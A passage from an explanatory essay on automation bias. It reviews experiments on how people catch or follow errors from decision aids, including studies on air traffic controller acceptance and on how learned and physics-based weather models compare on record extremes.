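Many participants in these experiments caught the machine's errors. In Manzey's second experiment, 77 of the 88 students rejected the system's wrong diagnosis. They had trained on the system, could work out the answer themselves and had access to all the evidence.

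How much people check also depends on the time and effort it takes. In Manzey's first experiment, students opened 97.6% of the necessary readings when two were enough to confirm a diagnosis, but completed 91.1% of the necessary steps when they also had to adjust the system and watch what happened. In a related study by Lorenz and colleagues, the most automated aid waited a fixed time for a veto before it acted. Its users spent longer checking than users of a less automated aid, perhaps because hurrying would have gained them nothing, though Manzey and colleagues caution that practice effects make the result hard to interpret. Checking an aid can also add more work than the aid saves. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer aid, because operators made the decisions themselves anyway and then had to check the computer as well.

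Professional skill does not reliably protect against machine errors. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an early simulator study in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of them did so, even though the cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist. With a traditional checklist, a quarter made the same mistake. In a 2023 study of breast X-rays, wrong advice from an AI system reduced accuracy among radiologists at every level of experience. Less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the advice, but in the airliner simulations experienced pilots missed more unannounced events than inexperienced ones. Experience may help people recognise a wrong answer without making them more likely to look for one.

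Automation bias sometimes causes few errors compared with the number an AI system prevents. BrainFacts reports a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments on knee scans. Their accuracy rose from 87.2% without an AI system to 96.4% with it. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias, or fewer than two scans in 100. Without help, the clinicians had misread almost 13 in 100.

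### What staged failures can measure

The aids in these experiments failed far more often than would be acceptable in a cockpit. Skitka's aid was wrong on 12 events in 100, and the gauge monitor missed two to seven faults every ten minutes. Researchers have little choice, because if an aid is wrong once in 10,000 uses, they would need about 500,000 uses to observe 50 errors.

Manzey and colleagues instead staged one failure per person after a run of good advice. This is more realistic, but each participant provides only one observation. In the group where seven of 14 students followed the wrong diagnosis, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 77%.

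Such experiments can show that an aid causes errors, because researchers can present the same event with and without it. They can also compare displays and types of training, but they can't show how often trained staff will miss an error in ordinary work. It isn't clear whether people catch more or fewer errors in the laboratory than on the job. Failures on the job are rarer, which should make people less watchful, but people at work know the system better, may have colleagues to consult, and face real consequences if they are wrong. Parasuraman and colleagues suspect that complacency would be a problem even with automation that is 99% reliable or better, but they tested nothing above 87.5%. Manzey and colleagues point out that skills and habits that develop over months or years at work had only hours to develop in the laboratory.

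A further limitation, which matters more for the choice between the two designs, is that the students had no failure mode to learn. Skitka spread the aid's errors evenly over the different kinds of event and shuffled their order, and the gauge faults came at unpredictable times. Real systems, like the flight planner, usually fail under particular conditions. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that a general warning ("this system is sometimes wrong") protects people poorly, but they provide very little evidence about what happens when users know the conditions under which a system fails.

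Designers can use that kind of knowledge too. In the knee-scan study, researchers examined how their AI system made its errors, then adjusted it to reduce its opportunities to mislead the clinicians.

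## Experiments comparing human-like aids with unlike ones

The experiments on automation bias varied how often an aid failed and how people checked it, but not how closely its mistakes resembled human ones. Testing the effect of that resemblance requires aids that are equally accurate and differ only in which cases they get wrong. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi built such aids for *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*.

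The experiments used three yes-or-no tasks. People judged from a photograph whether someone was over 21, predicted from a criminal record whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or predicted from a summary of a speed date whether one person wanted to see the other again. First, 305 Americans each answered all 50 questions in one task without help. They were right 72% of the time on ages and 59% on each of the other two tasks. Some questions were easy for nearly everyone, while most people got others wrong.

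The researchers then made the aids by reversing some of the correct answers. The human-like aid was wrong on the questions people most often got wrong, the reverse aid on the questions people most often got right, and a third aid on random questions. Each aid came in two versions, one as accurate as a majority vote of the 305 people (60% to 76%, depending on the task) and one that was 84% accurate.

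Another 596 people each used one of these aids on 50 questions. They gave an answer, saw the aid's answer, and could then change their own. After each of the first 25 questions, they learned whether they and the aid had been right. For the last 25, they got no feedback but gained or lost 10 cents per answer.

| | Human-like errors | Random errors | Reverse errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid contradicted the first answer | 26% | 44% | 57% |
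| User then switched to the aid's answer | 43% | 31% | 26% |
| Switches as a share of all decisions | 11% | 14% | 15% |
| User took opposing advice that was right | 47% | 37% | 36% |
| User took opposing advice that was wrong | 34% | 21% | 12% |

(The last two rows come from adding up the coefficients of the paper's regression.)

People were much more willing to take opposing advice from the human-like aid. But the reverse aid contradicted them more than twice as often, so it changed more of their decisions overall.

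### From switching rates to caught errors

Applying the joint-accuracy formula to these rates gives a rough estimate of each aid's value. Assuming equal numbers of users for each task and each version, people were right about 63% of the time alone and the aids about 75%. With only two possible answers, either the person or the aid must be right whenever they disagree, so the two accuracies determine how many disagreements each got right. Per 100 decisions, the human-like aid was right in about 19 of its 26 disagreements with people, and the reverse aid in about 34 of its 57.

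human-like aid: 63 + 0.47 × 19 − 0.34 × 7 ≈ 70

reverse aid: 63 + 0.36 × 34 − 0.12 × 22 ≈ 73

This agrees with the direct measurements by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, who found that accuracy rose slightly more with the reverse aid. The difference was only just statistically significant.

The aids differed far more in how many of their errors people caught. The same arithmetic gives these figures for every 100 decisions:

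| | Human-like errors | Random errors | Reverse errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid is wrong | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| User's first answer is wrong too | 18 | 9 | 2 |
| User is right at first but gives way | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| User is right and keeps the answer | 5 | 13 | 20 |
| Final accuracy | 70% | 70% | 73% |

So people caught about a fifth of the human-like aid's errors and four-fifths of the reverse aid's. Most of this gap follows from how much the researchers made each aid's errors overlap with people's own. But users' behaviour also differed. Those who had the right answer gave it up for mistaken advice 34% of the time with the human-like aid and 12% of the time with the reverse aid.

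Grgić-Hlača and colleagues say they have no evidence that changing the similarity of errors helps people tell good advice from bad. This seems too cautious about the reverse aid. Its users took right advice 24 percentage points more often than wrong advice, compared with 16 points for the random aid, a statistically significant difference. But users may have done this without understanding anything about the aid, because its wrong advice always came on easy questions, where people had good reason to be confident in their own answers.

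Being as persuasive as the human-like aid would not have made the reverse aid more useful in this experiment. If its users had taken 47% of its correct opposing advice and 34% of its wrong advice, the same rates as users of the human-like aid, they would have gained about 8.5 points instead of 9.5. Persuasiveness could still be an advantage if users of unlike aids turned down too much good advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which analyses a similar formula, shows that when an aid is more accurate than its user, taking more of its advice can improve results even if the user is poor at telling correct advice from wrong.

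Everyone answered before seeing the advice, which probably helped them catch errors because they could compare an absurd suggestion with their own answer. Manzey's engineering students, by contrast, saw the aid's answer first, and many followed a wrong diagnosis. Catching an error also depends on how hard the advice is to check. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reviewed individual questions and found that AI suggestions failed people when checking them took more effort than answering the question had, or when a suggestion distracted them from reading carefully.

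### How unlike real aids are

An aid that is wrong only where people are right is an artificial extreme. By the same rough calculation, the reverse aid's errors correlated with its users' errors at about −0.3, and the human-like aid's at about 0.4. Real systems are more like the second aid. Their errors correlated with people's at close to 0.4 in both Steyvers's experiment and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, where two language models' errors correlated with each other at 0.60. When Byun and Wilder prompted models to think differently from people, the correlation rarely fell below zero.

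So designers are unlikely to have to choose between the first and last columns of the table. They might move from the first column to near the middle one, where final accuracy is practically the same but people catch about half of the aid's errors instead of a fifth. That change would matter little to a dating service but a great deal to an airline that wants its crews to catch the aid's rare dangerous suggestions.

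Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest ways to adjust how similar a real aid is to people. Developers often have several models with about the same overall accuracy, and could choose among them by how much their errors overlap with people's. They could also have an aid withhold advice on some questions, such as those where they expect most people to disagree with it. The researchers recommend human-like aids where it is important that people follow particular pieces of advice. This is risky in safety-critical work, because people were also more likely to follow the human-like aid when it was wrong.

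### Absurd errors

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed what he called a modern Turing test. According to *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, the test allows a system to make mistakes that a person might make, but not ones that people would find absurd. The reverse aid fails this test by design because it is wrong exactly where the answer seems obvious.

People rated the reverse aid less useful, less accurate and less predictable than the human-like aid, although the two were equally accurate. They also rated it lower than the random aid on all three measures. They rated the human-like aid more predictable than the random one, but not significantly more useful or accurate. Kahneman's idea therefore fits the ratings of usefulness and accuracy well, because people penalised absurd errors more than they rewarded human-like ones.

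When making decisions, however, they took opposing advice about as often from the reverse aid as from the random one, and clearly more often from the human-like aid. One possible reason is that the human-like aid mostly erred on questions its users had also got wrong, so they had little reason to hold those mistakes against it.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested a related idea with 577 American adults and a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Each participant watched ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed. The tool failed on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others. Participants then said how much they would pay for a chance to use the tool and win 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

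The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. People who had seen failures on simple diagrams bid 23 cents, and those who had seen failures on complex ones bid 25. Anthis and colleagues had predicted a difference between these two groups, but the one they found was not statistically significant.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind unfamiliar errors as long as the pattern is clear. A calculator is unlike a person, but people know what it can and can't do. In this experiment, people learned the pattern "fails on small diagrams" about as easily as "fails on large ones".

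The test was not very sensitive. Raising the tool's failure rate from one in ten to five in ten should have cut the value of a turn with it by up to 20 cents, but bids fell by only six cents. If people barely adjust to the number of errors, a difference between kinds of error will be hard to detect. The experiment also measured whether people would use the tool, not whether they would notice its mistakes.

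### Replaying controllers' own solutions

Air traffic controllers had rejected several programs that proposed ways of keeping aircraft apart. Hilburn, Westin and Borst suspected that controllers did so because the solutions looked wrong to them. For instance, a program might always choose the shortest route when a controller would not. The researchers therefore studied conformance, the match between a machine's proposed solution and the one its user would have chosen. Westin (2017) gives a full account in his doctoral thesis, *Strategic Conformance*.

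Programs that reason like air traffic controllers had proved hard to build, so the researchers simulated a perfect version of such a program. Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland first worked through short traffic scenarios by hand. In each, two aircraft were on course to come too close, and the controller had to turn one or change its speed. Each conflict appeared four times, with the map rotated and the exit points renamed so that the controllers would not recognise it.

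Two weeks later the controllers faced the same conflicts, this time with advice they believed came from an automated system. Half of the suggestions replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and the rest replayed a colleague's different but workable one. Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each suggestion, and afterwards they said they had not recognised any of their own solutions.

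They accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. They also rated their agreement with their own solutions higher and responded to them faster, in 4.9 seconds on average compared with 5.9 for their colleagues'.

These results are about similarity to one particular person, since a colleague's solution is as human as one's own. The study can't show how controllers would have reacted to a plan that no controller would think of. Controllers rejected even their own solutions a quarter of the time, perhaps because they solved the same conflict differently from one day to the next, had since learned a better solution, or disliked taking advice from a machine.

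The faster responses may not be a benefit, since the students who caught the wrong diagnosis in Manzey's experiment had slowed down. A controller may approve a familiar plan quickly because it is good or because it does not prompt a closer look. Busy traffic raised acceptance by almost the same amount as familiarity did, with controllers accepting 74.6% of suggestions in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quiet ones. Traffic doesn't make the suggestions better, and Westin suspects that controllers under time pressure did not evaluate them fully.

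### A smaller effect in the follow-up

In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn studied 14 Swedish controllers to find the reason for the rejections. Nine were trainees. They accepted 14 of 18 suggestions (77.8%) based on their own solutions and 12 of 18 (66.7%) based on a colleague's. The difference of two decisions was not statistically significant.

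The five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 suggestions, so familiarity could hardly have raised acceptance further. Some said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. The researchers had told them that some suggestions came from a human controller and others from automation. In a questionnaire, they rated the "human" solutions as slightly safer and more like their own, although the solutions were identical.

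The study also measured how consistently the controllers worked. All 14 had solved one conflict by hand four times, and 11 of them made the same choice each time about whether to turn an aircraft behind the other or in front of it. Seven always chose behind and four always chose in front. If they had chosen at random, only about two of the 14 would have been so consistent. But the details varied, and only three always turned the same aircraft to the right.

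Each controller was thus fairly consistent on the broad plan, but controllers disagreed with each other. A program that copied "the controller" would have to choose among their plans, just as one that copied pilots would have to choose between passing north and south of the storm near Dallas. Even if it copied only one person, its designers would have to find out which features of a solution that person cares about. Otherwise it might reproduce the exact angle of a turn and miss the preference for passing behind.

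### Personal models in the MAHALO project

The MAHALO project replaced the disguised replays with advice from computer models. Westin, Borst and colleagues report the results in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. Thirty-four controllers in Italy and Sweden took part, most with long experience, and the analysis covers 32 of them. Each received three kinds of advice. Personal advice followed the controller's own habits, group advice followed the habits of the controllers in the study, and optimised advice ignored habits and aimed for safe separation with a small detour.

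The table shows which advice controllers agreed with more in the two conflicts they handled.

| Country | Angle of the conflict | Higher agreement | Lower agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 68° | Optimised | Personal, group |
| Italy | 134° | No consistent order | No consistent order |
| Sweden | 68° | Personal, optimised | Group |
| Sweden | 134° | Personal, group | Optimised |

Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable. The Swedish results partly support this, but the Italian ones do not. In the first Italian conflict, controllers even tended to rate the optimised advice as closer to their own way of working than the personal advice.

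Poor copying may explain some of this. The researchers had planned to train a model on each controller's solutions, but they had too little data and the models performed inadequately. Instead, they built the personal advice by looking for patterns in six solutions per conflict, and most controllers had varied their solutions. In an earlier project, van Rooijen and colleagues trained a separate neural network for each of 12 novices. Those networks predicted a person's choices better than networks trained on everyone's data, and were most accurate for consistent people.

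The optimised advice also differed between the countries. In Italy it came early, with a target separation between aircraft of about seven nautical miles, while in Sweden it came later, with a target of more than ten. Controllers generally responded better when the advised separation was close to the one they preferred. This suggests a modest form of imitation, in which the program searches for the best route but each controller sets the separation. Westin and colleagues propose research on such a hybrid.

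The project also varied how much the display explained. At the lowest level, controllers saw only the proposed heading. At higher levels, they also saw which headings would cause a conflict, and then a written explanation that included the planned separation. Explanations did not raise acceptance overall and sometimes seemed to lower it, perhaps because they made it easier for controllers to see that the plan differed from their own preference. This could be good for safety, since an explanation ought to make a bad plan easier to reject.

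### Acceptance is not safety

Controllers received no faulty advice in any of these three studies, so accepting a suggestion was never a dangerous mistake. In the first two, the researchers told them in advance that every suggestion would solve the conflict, though not always in the best way.

A controller may also accept a familiar plan that is wrong. Suppose a controller who habitually turns one aircraft behind another overlooks a third aircraft on that side. A program that has learned the habit will propose the same turn, and the controller will probably approve it. Westin and colleagues concede that conformance will sometimes "just reproduce human errors". In his thesis, Westin also raises the ethical concern that people can come to trust a personalised system regardless of how well it performs.

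A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could show some controllers their own past solutions in traffic where those solutions no longer work, show other controllers a colleague's equally faulty solutions, and count how often each group accepts them. The 34% and 12% from the experiment with lay people suggest that controllers would accept their own faulty solutions more often, but that extrapolates from guessing ages and speed dates to separating aircraft.

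The lay experiment and the controller studies have nearly opposite weaknesses. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues had hundreds of participants, random assignment and aids that were often wrong, so their results about switching are fairly solid for the people and tasks they studied. But the participants were online volunteers with no training in the tasks, the researchers had placed the errors by hand, and a wrong answer cost 10 cents at most. The controllers were professionals or trainees doing something close to their jobs, but there were few of them, the simulations were simplified, and none included an error for them to catch. The lay experiment deserves more weight on whether people notice mistakes, because it is the only one of these studies that measured this. The controller studies are more relevant to whether professionals will use an aid at all, though their results are mixed.

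Acceptance matters because an aid that controllers switch off can't prevent anything. Westin and colleagues propose a compromise in which a new system would at first give advice close to what each controller would do, then move gradually towards better solutions as trust grows. They did not test this. It might help controllers overcome their initial reluctance, but they would learn to trust the system while its advice was familiar and then carry that trust over to unfamiliar advice, which may also contain unfamiliar errors.

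### Results across many experiments

Most experiments on people and AI systems do not vary how human-like the AI's errors are, but together they show how often a person and an AI system perform better together than either does alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, the meta-analysis that Guo and colleagues cite, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) measured the difference between each combination and the better of its two members in standard deviations. The average was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so the combinations did somewhat worse on average than their better member. They tended to do better than that member when people alone outperformed the AI system, and worse when the AI system alone outperformed people.

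*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a later and largely automated review, reported a larger shortfall. AI agents found the studies, read them and extracted the results under a plan registered in advance. In experiments that also tested the AI system alone, the average was −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. With so little human involvement, the agents could have misread some studies in the same way, but the direction matches the earlier result, which people worked out by hand.

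The experiment with human-like and reverse errors fits the same pattern. Its participants reached an estimated 70% and 73% with aids that averaged 75%, so on average they would have done better by copying the aid. This comparison is demanding, though, because a person working with an aid can do worse than the better of the two and still do much better than the person alone.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the data from Vaccaro and colleagues, comparing studies in which people learned whether decisions had turned out right with studies in which they did not. Where the AI system also explained its advice, this feedback was associated with better combined performance, by about 0.60 standard deviations. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. This is only tentative evidence that feedback helps, because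 the interval around the 0.60 estimate runs from 0 to 0.94 and the studies differed in other ways too.

If this finding holds up, it should matter most for aids that are unlike their users, because people have to learn those aids' weak spots. Controllers and pilots seldom find out whether advice they rejected was right, because nobody flies the route they rejected.

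## Weather forecasting: where models and forecasters go wrong

Weather forecasters, unlike pilots who turn down a route, soon find out whether the advice they received was right, because their decisions don't affect the weather. Weather services have scored the accuracy of models and forecasters for decades, and those scores cover failures that occurred in real forecasting rather than in staged tests.

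A physics-based weather model starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, which a forecasting centre makes from measurements. The model divides the atmosphere into a grid, uses equations for air, heat and moisture to calculate how each cell will change over a short period, and repeats this until it reaches the day being forecast. Small errors in the starting estimate grow, so centres also run the model many times from slightly different starting points. The resulting set of forecasts, called an ensemble, gives a range of possible weather.

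Most learned weather models start from a similar estimate but contain no equations for the atmosphere. Developers train a neural network on decades of past weather to predict the atmosphere's next state from its current one with as little error as possible. Most use ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Tandon (2026) explains in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* that learned models need less computing power because they don't have to run thousands of equations.

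Neither physics-based nor learned weather models copy human forecasters. Physics-based models do calculations that no forecaster could finish in time. Learned models imitate the atmosphere using past weather, which is also the source of the corrections in Model Output Statistics (MOS). But a network trained only on past weather may do badly at predicting weather that has never happened before.

### How an average hides rare weather

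Researchers verify a forecast by comparing it with a later estimate of what the weather was at each grid point. They usually summarize the differences as the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference.

Rare events barely affect this number. Suppose one case in 1,100 is a heat record, and a model is typically off by 2 degrees on ordinary days but by 6 degrees on records. Its overall error is then 2.01 degrees, compared with 2.00 if it were equally accurate on records. Someone choosing between two models by their overall error would not notice that one was much worse on records.

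### Record-breaking weather in 2018 and 2020

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, scored the records separately. For every land cell outside Antarctica and every calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017. Any value in 2018 or 2020 beyond those limits counted as a record, so an unusually mild January day could be a heat record. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells, so these are not counts of separate events. Roughly one in 1,100 of that year's cases was a heat record.

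On the full 2020 data, three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, mostly outperformed HRES, the European Centre's high-resolution physics-based forecast. All three forecast wind better than HRES at nearly every range, and GraphCast and Fuxi also forecast temperature better at most ranges. But HRES forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than all three at almost every range, most clearly a few days ahead. The pattern was the same in 2018.

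The learned models also consistently underestimated extremes. They forecast too few records, and the temperatures they predicted were too low for hot records and too high for cold ones. The error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if each forecast had a soft limit near the most extreme value in the training data. The equations in HRES have no such limit. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the learned models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

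They also report that the learned models tend to fail on the same events, perhaps because they learned from the same data. Their evidence is weaker than it sounds, because they measured how far the models' forecasts of records agreed, and two good forecasts will agree somewhat even if their errors are independent, since both follow the weather. Later figures for 2022 support the claim better. GraphCast missed 70% of heat records and Pangu-Weather 82%, so at least 52% of the records must have been missed by both. For wind records the overlap was at least 87%. A forecaster who consulted both models would often have had no warning from either.

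### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring forecasts only on the days when a weather record was broken has a flaw that statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. A forecaster who predicted a record every day would do well on such a test, because it leaves out every day the prediction was wrong. A model that overpredicts extremes can therefore score better than one that is more accurate overall.

Zhang and colleagues addressed this in three ways. First, the scores on all the data showed no sign that any model's forecasts were exaggerated in a way that would catch more records. Second, they compared the models on both the share of actual records that each model forecast and the share of its forecast records that came true. At any given level of either measure, HRES did better on the other. Third, they looked only at cases where both HRES and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record, which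 avoids choosing cases by their outcome. HRES still had smaller errors.

Zhang himself is a co-author of a paper that complicates this answer. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, tested HRES and three learned models on records in 2022, at ranges from one to ten days. Their percentages give these figures for every 100 heat records:

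| Model | Records forecast | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES caught the most heat records but also raised by far the most false alarms. It caught 26 more records than Aurora, a newer learned model, but raised 88 more false alarms. HRES is therefore the better of the two only for users who consider a missed record more than about 3.3 times as harmful as a false alarm. A health service that opens cool rooms for the elderly would probably choose HRES.

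The models' ranking depended on how they were scored. HRES generally came first when only record days were counted. On a score that also counts false alarms, typically penalising them three times as heavily as misses, Aurora usually came first and HRES came last at the longer ranges. When Biegert and colleagues statistically corrected each model's forecasts before scoring them, HRES no longer came first consistently. They conclude that the models contain roughly the same information about extremes, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind, and differ mainly in how readily they forecast one.

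If that is right, much of the learned models' weakness is easy to design around. A forecaster who knows that GraphCast underestimates extremes can treat a forecast just short of the record as a warning. But the correction in the study was fitted and tested on the same year's data, so a version used in practice would probably help less.

### Is the ceiling real?

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) argues that forecast errors that grow with the margin by which an event breaks the record may not indicate failed extrapolation. Developers usually train single-forecast models to minimize squared error, and the forecast that does this is the average of the possible outcomes.

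Suppose a city's record high is 39°C and, as far as anyone can know two days ahead, it is equally likely to reach 36°C or 40°C. A model trained to minimize squared error should forecast the average, 38°C. Whenever the city breaks its record, that forecast will be 2 degrees too low. If the hotter possibility were 44°C, the model should forecast 40°C, which would be 4 degrees too low on the hotter days. So even an ideal model of this type would make larger errors the more a city exceeded its record.

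This can explain why the learned models fell short on records, but not why HRES did better. A single run that forecast 36°C or 40°C at random would be exactly right on half of the 40-degree days and 4 degrees off on the rest. Its average squared error on those days would be 8, compared with 4 for the forecast of 38°C. So HRES must have had better information about the record days or a bias towards extremes, or the learned models must have fallen short of the ideal average. The 2022 figures suggest some bias for heat, since HRES forecast about one and a half times as many heat records as occurred.

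The result also depends on which estimate of the weather is treated as true. Zhang and colleagues scored the standard learned models against ERA5 and HRES against its own starting estimate for the hour being forecast. They also scored versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather intended for daily use against the HRES estimate, and HRES still did better. But when Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison for forecasts two days ahead, all three learned models had smaller errors than HRES on temperature records when scored against ERA5, while HRES had the smallest errors when its own estimate was the reference. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference, so the finding about wind looks more robust than the one about heat and cold.

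The two reference datasets differ on which heat records were broken. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026), Wessel, Spuler and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in the HRES estimates, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The differences were especially visible over mountains and coasts, where the finer HRES grid picks up detail that ERA5 smooths out.

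### Newer models

The models in the April study were from an older generation that gives one forecast at a time. Newer learned models produce ensembles of forecasts, so they can show a small chance of record heat without changing the average forecast.

Wessel and colleagues tested two learned ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, against the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on heat in 2022. Depending on the forecast range, between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble. The share was 11% to 21% for WeatherGen and 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. The learned ensembles also did better on scores that count false alarms.

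Wessel and colleagues also corrected the physics-based ensemble with a statistical method related to MOS. This correction alone cut its complete misses to between 9% and 16%, about the same as the learned models. But the corrected ensemble forecast roughly 1.4 times as many heat records as occurred, so the learned ensembles still scored better on measures that count false alarms.

The results were worse when the forecasts were checked against thermometer readings. At 5,778 weather stations, 50% to 52% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the learned ensembles. The learned models still did better than the physics-based ensemble, for which the figure was 62% to 63%. Part of the reason for the misses may be that a forecast for a whole grid cell can't capture the temperature at one spot.

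Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on a coarser grid, also for 2022. Scored against ERA5, they beat the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records at nearly every range. The results for wind were mixed, and a small model, GenCast-mini, did 29% worse than the physics-based ensemble two days ahead. Even on heat records, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement two days ahead came from cases in which no record was set, so it gave fewer false alarms but was hardly any better when a record was set.

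Both studies cover only one year, and neither includes rain. Zhang and colleagues also left out rain, because ERA5's rainfall data have large regional biases. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) covers rain, temperature, wind and air pressure. In its tests, GraphCast and Fuxi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings after a statistical correction like the one Biegert and colleagues used.

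Learned weather models have forecast some extreme events better than others. Zhang and colleagues note that GraphCast predicted the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024 well, possibly because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. Weather that breaks a local record may still fall within the range of a global model's training data. In slides from May 2026, Zhang and colleagues add that learned models forecast the paths of tropical cyclones better than HRES does, but make larger errors about their strength than the physics-based models in daily use. The learned models forecast the North American winter storm of 2021 well, but did worse than HRES on that year's heatwave in the Pacific Northwest.

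The older single-forecast models tend to underestimate extremes, and a user who takes their forecasts at face value will miss most heat, cold and wind records. The evidence supports this claim better than the broader one that learned models can't forecast records. This failure is fairly easy to design around because the direction of the error is known in advance.

### What forecasters add to the models

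Forecasters at the US Weather Prediction Center draw maps of expected rainfall after looking at forecasts from several models. In *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014) measured how much the forecasters improved on the models. They used the threat score, which divides the number of correct forecasts of an event by the total of correct forecasts, misses and false alarms. Because false alarms lower the score, a forecaster can't raise it simply by predicting heavy rain everywhere.

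For an inch or more of rain on the first day, the forecasters scored 20% to 40% higher than two American physics-based models over two decades, and 5% to 15% higher than the European Centre's model between 2008 and 2012. One of the American models would have needed about 13 years to reach the forecasters' level at its long-term rate of improvement. However, the forecasters had later information, because they issued their maps three to seven hours after the models' output came in.

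By 2012, an automatic product that combined many models and corrected their recurring errors did about as well as the forecasters at this threshold, and it came out an hour earlier. One reason may be that beyond 36 hours the forecasters worked almost entirely by blending the models by eye, which a program can also do.

Forecasters improved less on the models when predicting extreme rain further ahead. For three inches or more, they clearly did better than the single models on the first day. On the third day, one of the American models beat them in 2001 and 2003, and the European model beat them in 2009. In 2011 and 2012, the forecasters' third-day predictions did not differ significantly from those of any model, after a correction for forecasting too much or too little rain overall. So forecasters helped with extreme rain when it was close enough for fresh observations to reveal something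 the models had missed, but they were not a reliable safeguard for rare events in general.

The size of a forecaster's change to the MOS temperature forecast mattered, and changes of at least 8°F (4.4°C) generally brought large improvements. This suggests that overriding a formula only in glaring cases can work, which Dawes's hospital example had left open. Unlike most clinicians, the forecasters could check every decision against the outcome within a week. Even so, they did not beat the best corrected ensemble on temperature either.

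The forecasters did not work independently of the models. Between 1993 and 2012, their yearly scores for first-day rain correlated with those of the two American models at 0.91 and 0.88. Some of that correlation may reflect the fact that both faced the same easy and difficult years, but Novak and colleagues attribute the forecasters' long-term progress directly to better models.

### Snellman's warning

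Forecasters add nothing if they only repeat the model's output. Snellman (1977), chief of scientific services for the western region of the US National Weather Service, thought many were starting to do this. In *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance*, he wrote that a forecaster could come to work, put the computer's forecast into words and go home without using any knowledge of meteorology. He called the habit "meteorological cancer" because it was spreading slowly.

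He blamed incentives more than laziness. Forecasters who departed from the computer's forecast usually faced criticism if they were wrong but seldom received praise if they were right. It was therefore safest to follow the computer's forecast, whatever they thought of it.

He knew that his evidence of decline was thin. The quality of one national series of forecast charts had stopped improving after 1969, which he thought was probably partly because the computer models had stopped improving and partly because forecasters had begun to defer to them. In Chicago, forecasts got slightly worse over six years and then recovered, but he said he needed more information before reading much into that.

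In December 1975 his region started a programme that each week compared every office's rain forecasts with those from MOS and ranked the offices by how much they had improved on it. That winter the region's forecasters issued their best rain probabilities to date, and their lead over MOS grew, especially in the later part of the forecast. This was one winter with no comparison group, so the weather may have helped. Still, unlike the reminders that failed in Skitka's simulator, the programme showed forecasters every week how often they had been right to disagree with the machine.

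Snellman also reported that MOS and the forecasters scored about the same on airport forecasts under the official scoring system. But when the cloud base fell below 1,000 feet, which matters a great deal to a pilot trying to land, MOS had predicted it 11% of the time and the forecasters 28%. Like scores taken only on record days, these percentages leave out false alarms, but they do show that similar average scores can hide a large difference in the cases that matter most.

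Snellman doubted that a forecaster could accept the computer's output until a crisis came and then perform well. He compared this to sending an athlete into a decisive game without practice. Bainbridge made much the same argument about factory operators six years later. *The Future of Humans*, a later article by members of the forecasting profession, traces concern about reliance on models back to Snellman and says that reliance has been particularly evident in the National Weather Service since the late 1990s.

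### Using both kinds of model

A researcher told Tandon that some major forecasting centres now run learned models beside physics-based ones, and Wessel and colleagues report that centres are beginning to add learned models to their blends. *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), KIT's press release for the April study, recommends running the two in parallel and not relying on learned models alone where the stakes are high.

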